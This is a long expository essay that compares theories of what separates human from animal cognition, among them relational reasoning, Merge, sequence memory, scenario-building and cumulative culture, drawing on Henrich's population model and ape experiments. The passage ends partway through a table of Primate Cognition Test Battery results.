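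Early results suggested that only language-trained chimpanzees could do this. Later, chimpanzees with no language training but some experience of tokens as symbols passed, as did three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training. Baboons and pigeons passed when shown larger groups of pictures. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) reported that capuchin monkeys passed. Crows have also passed. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* reports that bees recognised relational similarity in matching tasks.

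Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display is, without comparing relations. It needs only the rule "if the sample has little variety, choose the display with little variety". Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is 0 bits for any number of identical icons, 4 bits for sixteen different icons and 1 bit for two different icons. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find it harder to tell "different" from "same" when there are fewer icons.

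Two baboons did this in an experiment that also included two people. All four learned the task with groups of 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before, but the baboons did no better than chance whenever the two icons differed. The baboons still did as well as before when the icons were identical, since the entropy was still zero.

The result is good evidence about those baboons but weaker evidence about apes, which have passed with pairs. Penn and colleagues think apes use the same method and are just more sensitive to small amounts of variety. They may be right, but this explanation could fit any success at relational matching. They accept this, and say the task can't show, even in principle, that an animal has an abstract concept of sameness.

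Failures are also hard to interpret, because preschoolers fail too, tending to match objects and ignore relations. Reindl and colleagues cite a study in which four-year-olds passed after practising a simpler matching task, and another in which they did better when a story gave the problem a causal setting. These children could compare relations but hadn't realised the task called for it, and the same may be true of some animals. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that the right early experiences might bring out more advanced relational thought in animals.

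Better evidence for the theory is how little animals carry over from one task to another. One group of baboons learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to tell food from other things. When they then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or neither was, they needed an average of 14,576 further trials to get 80% right with new pairs. A child who knows the word "same" can apply it to colours, tunes and stories, perhaps partly because she has the word. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether external symbol systems produced the gap. Penn and colleagues think neither language nor culture alone can explain it.

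The best evidence against them comes from a chimpanzee named Sarah, who reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also completed analogies between geometric figures, but later tests suggested that she was only counting changes. She treated changing a figure's colour and shape as equivalent to changing its size and filling, which a person would see as different, because each involved two changes. When Penn and colleagues wrote, nobody had repeated the padlock result with Sarah or any other animal.

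A more decisive test would use a scale model. In one series of experiments, seven chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a model of a room or outdoor enclosure, then searched the real one for a real can. Six did better than chance when each hiding place looked different. When the hiding places looked identical, leaving position as the only clue, two of the seven did better than chance. But the four positions never changed, so those two may have learned which spot in the model went with which real spot. If chimpanzees still succeeded when the experimenter moved the hiding places before every trial, they would probably be comparing one layout with another, which would seriously challenge Penn and colleagues' view.

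Their theory explains breadth well. Someone who has seen a dam hold back water may think of using a fence to hold back sheep, though the two look nothing alike. An animal that could only compare appearances would have to solve each problem separately. Penn and colleagues propose that language, causal reasoning and social reasoning all draw on a single "supermodule" for relations. They add that it is necessary for these abilities but not sufficient, so humans must have needed other changes too. This makes the theory more believable, but a less complete account of the step from chimpanzees to humans.

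Gärdenfors (2021), in *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure*, claims that humans reason about forces, while other primates understand causes only as actions. In one comparison, chimpanzees used hammerstones on Panda nuts but opened hard Irvingia nuts with their teeth, while people used stones on many kinds of nut. However, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas have followed a trail of yoghurt to a leaking cup out of sight, which looks like reasoning from an effect to an absent cause. They may just have been following the food, though, because they ignored the trail when it didn't match the hidden food.

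Penn and colleagues call the difference a discontinuity, though they say all biological differences are ultimately a matter of degree. Unlike Cantlon and Piantadosi, they hold that evolution added a new system on top of the old one, and that a larger brain or more processing capacity alone is unlikely to have produced it. They base this partly on LISA, a computer model that links a role to whoever fills it by making artificial neurons fire in sync. Researchers find it hard to get a neural network to do this, but their difficulty is weak evidence about what evolution could achieve by enlarging a brain.

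### Joining words, and joining the results

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that humans have a unique mental operation, Merge, which joins two units into one. To build the sentence "Anna reads books", Merge first joins "reads" and "books" into {reads, books}. It then joins "Anna" to that unit, which gives {Anna, {reads, books}}. The result is also a unit, so it can go inside a longer sentence, such as "Bob thinks Anna reads books". Merge can always reuse its output in this way, so there is no longest sentence.

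*Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) sets out the evolutionary argument that Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick built on this idea. In their view, an operation either can use its own output or can't, so nobody can have half of Merge. They write that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield." They conclude that a single mutation gave one person Merge, probably by slightly rewiring the brain, and that it then spread to everyone before modern humans left Africa.

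*How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a 2014 essay that Chomsky co-wrote, adds that only about 100 protein-coding genes differ between modern humans and Neanderthals, so there doesn't seem to have been time for large-scale changes. The essay acknowledges that its theory of language is far from established. In *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, Lieberman (2015) replies that language evolved over millions of years from much older abilities, mainly for communication.

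de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument for a single mutation with population genetics. A mutation has to occur before it can spread, so they estimated the probability of each. Suppose that carriers of a mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other people. In a population of thousands, their formula for the chance that one new mutation spreads to everyone comes to about

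1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

| Advantage, s | Chance of spreading to everyone |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring has about five times as good a chance of spreading as one that increases it by a tenth, but mutations with such large benefits are far rarer. If mutations with the smaller benefit occurred a thousand times as often (an invented figure), they would be nearly 190 times as likely to occur and then spread. Several mutations with small benefits can also spread at the same time. De Boer and colleagues conclude that a medium number of mutations with medium effects is the most likely history.

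They reached this result while accepting Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and the idea that Merge helped people to think. This last assumption favours a single mutation, because if the main benefit of language had been communication, the first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to and would have gained almost nothing from it.

Berwick and Chomsky could still object that small mutations would bring no benefit until Merge was complete. Martins and Boeckx answer that an operation can be indivisible in a mathematical description and still depend on many parts of the brain. Half-counting and half-bipedalism are also hard to imagine, but few people would conclude that counting or walking upright came from one mutation.

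They also argue that Merge may have come in two stages. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link between "dog" and "chased" is nested inside the link between "cat" and "escaped". In some Swiss German sentences the links cross, and crossed links take more memory to track than nested ones. Our ancestors could therefore have handled nested links long before they could handle crossed ones.

These replies seriously weaken the case for a single mutation, but Merge could still be new and unique to humans even if many mutations produced it. The best test is to look for Merge in other animals. In 2025, field researchers reported that wild bonobos and chimpanzees combine calls, and that the meaning of some combinations depends on the calls in them. Combining meanings is therefore probably older than language. But pairs of calls aren't enough to show that apes have Merge, because an ape could learn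 each pair separately. Researchers would need to find apes treating a pair as a unit and joining it to something else.

In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, two carrion crows learned to peck brackets in a nested order, such as { ( ) }. The experimenters then mixed in new combinations and rewarded any order on these, so the crows couldn't learn the answer from the rewards. According to the study, the crows produced nested sequences. However, four brackets allow only one level of nesting, and the brackets had no meaning. An animal that nested meaningful units several levels deep, with new material, would refute the claim that only humans have Merge.

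Chomsky and his colleagues explain breadth by treating language mainly as an instrument of thought. Many crafts involve nested plans. For example, someone fixing a spear point to a shaft may need to make glue first, and can treat all of the gluemaking as one step in the larger plan. But people who can form nested plans still have to find out which ones work. The essay Chomsky co-wrote says that children's ability to learn any human language has stayed the same for at least 10,000 years. If so, Merge may have made metalworking and rocketry possible, but something else must explain why people learned them when they did.

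### Remembering what came first

The sequence hypothesis holds that only humans remember the exact order of events. It grew out of work by Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind, who study behaviour and cultural evolution. They think that when an animal sees a green light followed by a red one, it keeps a fading memory trace of each, but no record of which came first. The red trace is usually stronger because it is newer. But if the green light stayed on much longer, its trace might be stronger, as if it had come last. Ghirlanda and colleagues found that animals confuse red–green with green–red and even with green–green, sometimes after thousands of trials.

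None of those experiments had tested this explanation in great apes. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, therefore tested bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. They first tested memory for a single colour. Two bonobos, Kanzi and Teco, saw a blue or yellow square and, after a delay, had to pick the matching square from two. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

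| Delay | Kanzi | Teco |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 88% |
| 2 seconds | 71% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 58% | 57% |
| 10 seconds | 55% | 53% |

At ten seconds, neither score was reliably better than guessing. Humans can do this kind of task without error after 48 hours.

In the test of order, the whole screen turned one of two colours, A or B, for a second and then, after a brief gap, the same colour or the other one. Four bonobos had to press a button on the left after AB and one on the right after AA, BA or BB. They averaged 2,370 trials each. In the last 120 trials, they averaged 46% correct on AB and between 50% and 52% on the other sequences. Kanzi did best, with just over 60% correct across all his trials. Five students took a similar test with a computer mouse and averaged 79% after about 22 trials.

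The gap is striking, but it is weaker evidence about memory for order than it seems. AB made up half the trials and each other sequence a sixth. An animal that ignored the first colour and pressed left whenever the second was B would get only BB wrong and score 83%, not counting the repeats that followed each mistake. Kanzi and Teco could remember a colour that had only just disappeared, so they had enough memory to use this rule, but they didn't find it. Perhaps they didn't understand what the buttons had to do with the colours. A student could also have used this shortcut to reach 80%, the score at which the test ended. Lind and colleagues report that the students learned all four sequences, but 22 trials would include only about four of BB, the only sequence on which the shortcut fails.

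Lind and colleagues also tested the idea of fading traces directly. They showed Kanzi and Teco two pictures in a row, varied how long each stayed on the screen, and let the bonobos choose between them. The bonobos chose the more recent picture about three quarters of the time, but the durations made no reliable difference, so the test neither supported nor ruled out the idea.

Other animals can learn to tell short sequences apart. In one study, capuchin monkeys reached 90% accuracy after 820 to 2,520 trials. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind say that animals do this without a faithful record of order. To refute them, an animal would have to master arbitrary sequences in a few dozen trials, do the same with new ones, and have no shortcut available.

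Planer and Tennie (2025) raise two other cases in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, a review of the book in which the three develop their theory. Some young birds copy the order of sounds in a song that they wouldn't otherwise produce. Baboons use what they know about family and rank to interpret series of calls, including ones they have never heard before. Birds may have a special memory that works only for song, but the baboon case is harder to dismiss because baboons seem to fit the calls into a detailed picture of their social world.

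Order matters in speech, cooking, toolmaking and planning, so a better memory for it could help with all of them. Among these theories, this is probably the simplest explanation for the breadth of human abilities. It also raises the question of why other animals haven't evolved such a useful memory. *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* (Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by calculating when remembering sequences is worthwhile. The main drawback is that remembering order brings back the combinatorial explosion, since ten kinds of event make 1,000 possible series of three. According to a summary for the Cultural Evolution Society (2024) conference, remembering order is worthwhile only if the animal can ignore irrelevant information, meets many useful sequences and has plenty of time to learn.

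Human children meet these conditions because they have long childhoods among helpful adults. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind think the genetic changes were quite small, and that people then built up most of their mental skills, including thinking with mental models, through culture. On their theory, the broad range of human abilities began with better memory for order and developed mostly through culture.

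### Imagining situations and sharing them

The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf thinks that two traits together set humans apart. One is nested scenario-building, in which people imagine situations they aren't in, fit them into longer stories and compare several possible futures. The other is a drive to exchange thoughts. Each makes the other more useful. For example, a woman who imagines crossing a river on a log can foresee some of what might go wrong, and a neighbour who has tried it can warn her of problems she missed.

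People can imagine scenarios about almost anything, so the theory explains the breadth of human intelligence fairly easily. But apes seem to have some of the same ability, which is a difficulty for the theory. A chimpanzee will walk away from a termite mound, break a thin stick off a tree and bring it back to fish for termites. Gärdenfors thinks this takes mental images of the stick and of how to use it.

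He also describes an experiment in which apes did less well. An experimenter dropped a reward into a forked tube, and it fell unseen into one of two cups. A sound indicated which cup, coming either before the drop or after it, as if the reward had made the sound on landing. Four-year-olds did better when the sound came after, which suggests they had worked out the hidden cause. Chimpanzees and three-year-olds only guessed. Most three-year-olds already talk in sentences, so whatever this test measures can't be necessary for language.

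Suddendorf's theory is harder to refute than the others because it depends on a combination of two abilities, planning for several possible futures and telling others about them, and an animal with only one of these is not a counterexample. The best evidence against it would be apes that regularly did both but still learned no more crafts than other apes do.

Suddendorf also doubts that there was ever a sharp break. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a reply to Penn and colleagues, he argues that human and animal minds look discontinuous because all our closest relatives are extinct. (An autapomorphy is a trait that only one lineage has.) He thinks it is too early to attribute the difference to any one trait. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, psychologists could give them the same tests, and might well find scores at many points between those of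 chimpanzees and humans. Penn and colleagues deny that any intermediate minds survive, but not that they once existed.

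## The view that accumulated culture made the difference

Some researchers think that much of what separates humans from chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture rather than from individual minds. In their view, people can learn thousands of crafts mainly because earlier generations worked those crafts out, kept them and became good at passing them on. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers were already arguing in 1714 that inventions owe more to time and collective effort than to individual genius. The best-known defenders of this view today are the psychologist Michael Tomasello, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. None of them expects a chimpanzee raised in a human family to become an engineer, so they also have to explain what humans bring to culture that chimpanzees don't.

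The view is most convincing for crafts that nobody could work out alone. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) describes how the hunter-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made arrows with bone tips. The work took 14 steps, four kinds of wood, six other materials and seven tools, four of them made only for this purpose. Small mistakes in straightening the shaft or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow. A clever adult who had never seen one would probably not discover the whole procedure in a lifetime, but a Fuegian child could learn it from people who knew it.

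### How the ratchet works

Tomasello compares the growth of culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but can't slip back. With a weapon like the Fuegian arrow, the process might go as follows:

1. Somebody invents something useful, perhaps by accident. A hunter finds that a bone tip goes in deeper than a wooden one.
2. Other people copy it accurately. If they copied the bone tip but not the way of fixing it to the shaft, the tips would fall off and they would give up.
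3. The group keeps the technique after the inventor dies, because enough young people have learned it.
4. Somebody improves it, for instance by cutting barbs into the bone, and others copy the improved version.

The next generation then starts with barbed tips, and its inventors can work on something else.

Accurate copying matters because communities lose improvements as well as gain them. Suppose a community adds one improvement to its arrows in each generation but also forgets a fixed share of those it already has. The total stops growing when the community forgets one improvement for every one it adds. It levels off at two if the community forgets half of its improvements in each generation, at ten if it forgets a tenth, and at a hundred if it forgets a hundredth. So a species that can build on earlier improvements could still accumulate very few if it copies them inaccurately.

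Some researchers would not call two improvements cumulative culture. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) reserve the term "ratchet effect" for changes that build up beyond what individuals could achieve alone. The Fuegian arrow meets that standard, but a slightly better stick for reaching termites may not.

### Inborn social skills or learned "gadgets"

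Tomasello thinks natural selection gave human infants social skills that apes lack. From about nine months, babies follow other people's gaze, point at things just to share their interest in them, and use an adult's actions to work out what the adult is trying to do. On his account, these skills came first and made accurate copying, teaching and working together possible.

Heyes argues in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* that culture produces most of these skills too. Her model case is reading. Practised readers have brain circuits that respond to written words, but writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built those circuits. Children develop them by learning to read. Heyes thinks they learn to imitate in a similar way. A baby can't see her own face, so she has to learn that the feeling of raising her eyebrows goes with the sight of raised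 eyebrows. She can learn this from mirrors and from adults who copy her expressions. According to Heyes, humans inherit a friendlier temperament, a stronger interest in faces and voices, and more powerful versions of learning processes that other animals share.

Henrich gives inborn skills a larger role than Heyes does. He thinks natural selection shaped how people choose whom to copy, in particular their tendency to copy skilled, successful and prestigious people.

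If children learn from conversation that other people have minds, as Heyes's theory holds, those who miss out on conversation should learn it late. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign to them do pass false-belief tests late, often by several years. This fits Heyes's theory, but an inborn skill might also need conversation to develop.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review studies of many species and find support for the idea that other animals also build the skills they need to survive from what they learn socially while growing up. The cultural view is compatible with some other explanations of the human step. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that even cultural theories that include inborn social skills rely heavily on general learning and memory, so evidence for culture is not necessarily evidence against greater information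 capacity.

### When skills improve and when they decay

A ratchet can slip if too few people take part. Henrich's model shows how this could happen. It follows a group of people who all practise one skill, such as making fishing nets. Every learner picks out the most skilled person and tries to copy her. Most of the copies come out worse than the original, but a few come out better through luck or experiment. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

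−α + β(ε + ln N)

- α (alpha) is how far the most common result of copying falls below the expert's skill. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β (beta) is how much the results vary. When β is large, learners make very different mistakes, and more of them happen to do better than the expert.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another. It can include several groups that are in regular contact.
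- ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows more and more slowly as N increases.
- ε (epsilon) is a constant, about 0.577, that comes from the lopsided curve Henrich uses to describe the results of copying.

Only the α term pulls skill down. The other term pushes it up, because larger groups tend to have better experts. A learner who can choose among 1,000 net-makers will find a much better one to copy than a learner who can choose among ten. The two terms balance when

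N = e^(α/β − ε)

and below that number the skill decays.

With β = 1, an easier skill with α = 5 needs about 83 people, and a harder one with α = 8 needs about 1,674. The table shows how average skill changes per generation, in whatever units measure the skill.

| People who learn from one another | Easier skill | Harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,674 | +3.00 | 0 |
| 800 | +2.26 | −0.74 |
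| 80 | −0.04 | −3.04 |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 to 800, people keep getting better at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one, even though their brains haven't changed.

Better copying can make up for a smaller group. If α for the harder skill falls from 8 to 7, the skill needs only about 616 people instead of 1,674. Each further drop of one unit divides the number by about 2.7, so modest improvements in how well individuals learn can greatly reduce the group size a skill requires.

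### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which people had reached on foot from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

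Some of the difference seems to reflect losses. Seven thousand years ago, people at the Rocky Cape site left one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to 15, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from Tasmanian sites. Meanwhile, stone tools became slightly finer, as one would expect if only the harder skills were decaying. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans came, and that about 800 of them would have learned any one craft from one another.

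The cold doesn't explain the losses. Tierra del Fuego has a similar climate and lies farther south, but its people had bows, seal nets and several kinds of barbed spear. At least twice as many people lived there, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which were harder to make. The fish bones are also doubtful evidence of fishing, because some may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered.

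Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, rather than all copying the most skilled person. In simulations where everyone copied a parent, or everyone copied the majority, group size made no difference to skill. They add that people who lose their best fishers can practise more or find other food instead of switching to simpler equipment.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply from the same year, answer that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is noticeably better. Among the Aka, a foraging people of central Africa, learners turn to great hunters and prestigious shamans. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for a mixture. If a share p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, average skill changes by

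p × (−α + β(ε + ln N))

With p = 0.1, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the group size at which it starts to decay is the same.

That formula optimistically assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. Suppose instead that they lose as much as those who copy the expert. Progress then depends on the learners who copy her, since they are the most likely to surpass her. If half of all learners copy her, the harder skill in the table requires about 3,350 people, roughly twice as many as before. If only a tenth do, it requires about 17,000. So the objection raises the population the model requires, but refutes the model only for societies in which nobody learns from skilled people other than their parents.

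The evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two studies, one of 10 groups in Oceania and one of 45 small-scale food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no such link, and four of those linked complexity only to environmental risk. Henrich and colleagues reply that these four studies counted the people in each group, whereas the model concerns how many people share information, which may include people in neighbouring groups. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because few records show who learned from whom.

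Tasmania is therefore a doubtful example of a process that could well be real. Henrich and colleagues left their discussion of the island for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. Their critics don't deny that populations matter. Vaesen (2012), in *From individual cognition to populational culture*, concedes that individuals' mental abilities can't fully explain cumulative culture without models of how whole populations learn.

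### Children, chimpanzees and monkeys with a puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave versions of one puzzle box to chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, 2012). Sliding a door uncovered a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The chimpanzees and monkeys could get carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children could get increasingly large and attractive stickers.

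| | Time with the box | Reached only the second stage | Reached the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| About 20 capuchins | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, the experimenters trained one female to complete all three stages and let the others watch her, but watching didn't help them much.

The children treated the box as a shared project. They gave each other instructions 23 times, with remarks like "push that button there", and handed over stickers they had won 215 times. No chimpanzee or capuchin instructed another or voluntarily gave food away. Nine of the 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction, and the other six had received stickers or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight children who didn't complete the first stage had received neither instruction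 nor stickers and had not mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues conclude that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity.

The contrast between the species is striking, but the correlations among the children may have another explanation. A child who stays beside the box longer has more time to solve it and more chances to hear advice and receive stickers. Dean and colleagues think a third factor is unlikely to explain their results, since the teacher and the learner are different children, but persistence is a plausible one. The rewards may also have mattered. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

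A more serious problem is that children can also reach the third stage of the box on their own, as Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) later found in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. Social help may have made success more likely, but the box doesn't test whether a group can build something that none of its members could invent. Reindl and Tennie gave young children an open-ended tower-building task, in which each child built on what earlier ones had done, and found no ratchet effect, so a human brain evidently isn't enough to start the ratchet at that age.

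Cantlon and Piantadosi see the experiment as evidence for their own theory. Some chimpanzees and capuchins managed the shorter solutions, but only the children commonly managed the longest, possibly because it required more information than the animals could handle. The data fit that explanation too, but memory isn't the only difference between a group of children and a group of chimpanzees, and it doesn't explain the children's instructions and gifts.

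### Animals that learn what they did not invent

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals could learn from others a skill they had failed to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held open a drawer that would otherwise shut, put the ball in and closed the drawer. None of the chimpanzees worked this out in three months, although they had everything they needed. The experimenters then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

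Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before she could push a red tab that gave access to sugar water. Bees without a demonstrator failed even with up to 24 days to try, which is a large part of a worker's life. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. A third of the bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without receiving that extra reward.

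Human trainers supplied the inventions in both experiments, and no animal improved on them, so the experiments show copying but not a complete ratchet. They also don't prove that the animals could never have found the solutions, since a larger group might have done so in a few years. But copying something one couldn't readily invent used to look like a distinctively human ability, and if bumblebees have it, it can't be what set humans apart.

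Chimpanzee culture in the wild may accumulate a little when groups exchange members. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared genetic signs of recent migration between chimpanzee populations with the foraging techniques each population used. Populations connected by migration were more likely to share techniques that need a set of tools, such as a stout stick to open a termite nest and a thin one to fish inside it. The link was much weaker for simple tools, which separate groups could easily invent independently. Females usually move to another community when they mature, and they may take techniques with them. The evidence is only a correlation, and connected populations may also have similar habitats. But like Henrich's model, it suggests that contact between groups helps the harder techniques survive.

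### Cumulative culture and open-ended culture

Such findings have changed the debate. In *Human cumulative culture*, Dean, Vale and colleagues (2014) still contrasted animal traditions with human culture, which they called "unambiguously cumulative". In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread from group to group and become more complex over time, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024).

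Morgan and Feldman consider human culture unique because it is open-ended. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, animal cultures affect a few important activities, such as feeding and courtship, while human cultures cover a huge and growing range, from clothing and table manners to storytelling. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already described human culture as an open-ended evolutionary system.

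A cultural ratchet explains how a craft gets better, but explaining generality also requires explaining why anybody takes up a new one. Whales could improve their songs for a million years without developing any other skill. Humans keep adding domains, and advances in one can help another. Potters' kilns helped people smelt metal, and metal tools improved carpentry. A community with five techniques has ten pairs it could try to combine, while a community with 50 has 1,225. Even if only one pair in a hundred is useful, the larger stock gives about 12 new possibilities, while the smaller one probably gives none.

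Open-endedness describes the difference better than accumulation does, but it doesn't explain why human culture became open-ended. Morgan suspects that animals have trouble imagining long sequences of actions or plans with subgoals. If he is right, the cultural view must be combined with greater capacity or with one of the theories of a new kind of thinking. Alternatively, culture might become open-ended only once a community has enough techniques to combine. That would be a threshold effect, though the arithmetic about pairs doesn't show that one occurred.

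### Apes in human families and humans cut off from others

If culture alone made the difference, apes that grew up among people should develop human abilities. In the early 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald for nine months. Gua was ahead of Donald at many physical tasks but didn't learn to speak. Donald began to copy her food calls. Another chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say only about four words after years of training in the home of Keith and Catherine Hayes.

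Speech is an unfair test for apes because they have poor control over their voices. The bonobo Kanzi, who grew up among people at a research centre, shows that an ape can understand much more than it can say. At the age of eight, he responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have heard before. A two-year-old girl named Alia managed 66%. Kanzi also learned to strike sharp flakes from stones and cut with them. No wild bonobo is known to do this, so a human upbringing helps apes. But Kanzi never told stories or asked why, as children begin to do soon after the age of two.

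Few apes have been raised in human households, and their bodies and interests don't suit the lessons. Still, all of them have stopped far short of the abilities of an ordinary human adult, despite far more deliberate teaching than many children get. So Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that culture can't be the whole explanation, though the inherited difference could as easily be a stronger interest in other people as a better memory.

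The opposite test would be to see how much humans with little culture reinvent. Nobody could ethically bring up children that way, and neglected children have usually suffered too much other harm to settle the question. Isolated communities are better evidence. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and went without them for about forty years, although all three would have helped them get badly needed food. Inuit from Baffin Island then arrived and taught them again. Henrich gives a similar example from the Torres Islands in the Pacific, where people whose ancestors must have come in seaworthy canoes were using flimsy bamboo rafts by the early twentieth century.

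These people had ordinary human brains, good materials and strong reasons to reinvent what they had lost, but they didn't do so for decades or longer. An isolated group can lose a craft through bad luck as well as poor copying. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, note that large populations are better protected against chance losses and have more inventors.

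But humans don't need to learn everything from earlier generations. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils shared no sign language, and their teachers didn't know one. Within a couple of decades, successive groups of children had created a language with its own grammar. No group of apes has done anything like it. So some human abilities develop readily wherever people are together, while others, such as building a kayak, can be lost when the last expert dies.

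### How brains and culture can push each other past a threshold

Both terms in Henrich's formula can change as culture grows. Useful techniques favour people who copy well, so α falls over the generations. Better techniques also produce more food, which supports more people and raises N. Each change lets people keep harder techniques, which reward good learners even more.

Such a cycle could make a tiny change in the brain look enormous. Suppose two lineages each have 1,000 members learning from one another, with β = 1. The amount a typical learner loses, α, is 7.6 in the first lineage and 7.4 in the second, whose members copy very slightly better. Average skill changes by −7.6 + 7.485 = −0.115 per generation in the first lineage and by −7.4 + 7.485 = +0.085 in the second. The two values of α differ by less than 3%, but if the lineages start level, then after 100 generations the first has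 lost 11.5 units of skill and the second has gained 8.5.

A psychologist who tested adults from both lineages would find that those from the second could do far more, and might wrongly conclude that they had a new mental faculty. She could check by swapping some newborns between the lineages and testing them as adults. The swapped children would do about as well as the people who raised them, which would show that most of the gap came from what each community taught. Without such a swap, a culture that passed its threshold would look like a jump in individual intelligence. For the same reason, the dates of complex stone tools can't show by themselves when brains changed.

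People have in effect carried out half of this exchange by raising apes. Gua, Viki and Kanzi gained a good deal from it but didn't catch up with humans, so the inborn difference between the species must be much larger than the one in the example. The other half would be to give human children only the techniques of a chimpanzee community to learn from. They would probably still talk to one another before long, but the evidence from kayaks and canoes suggests that they would die long before anyone in their community built a boat.

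## What tests of chimpanzees and humans show

If humans have more general capacity than chimpanzees, they should do better on nearly every basic mental test, whether it involves objects, numbers or other people. If they instead gained one new faculty, or a special skill at learning from others, they should do much better on the tests that use it and about as well on the rest. Psychologists have found both patterns. Children of two and a half do much better than apes on social tasks but about as well on physical ones, while humans outperform other animals in almost all experiments on learning and memory.

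### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children. The tasks were meant to test team member Tomasello's idea that human infants have social skills that apes lack. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children came from a German city and were all within two months of two and a half years old. They had been talking for about a year but wouldn't start school for several more.

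The whole set, known as the Primate Cognition Test Battery, took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days. In many tasks an experimenter hid a reward under one of two or three cups, and the participant pointed to a cup through a hole in a window or mesh. These are the percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
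| Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Follow a reward moved inside a small cup | 79 | 64 | 60 |
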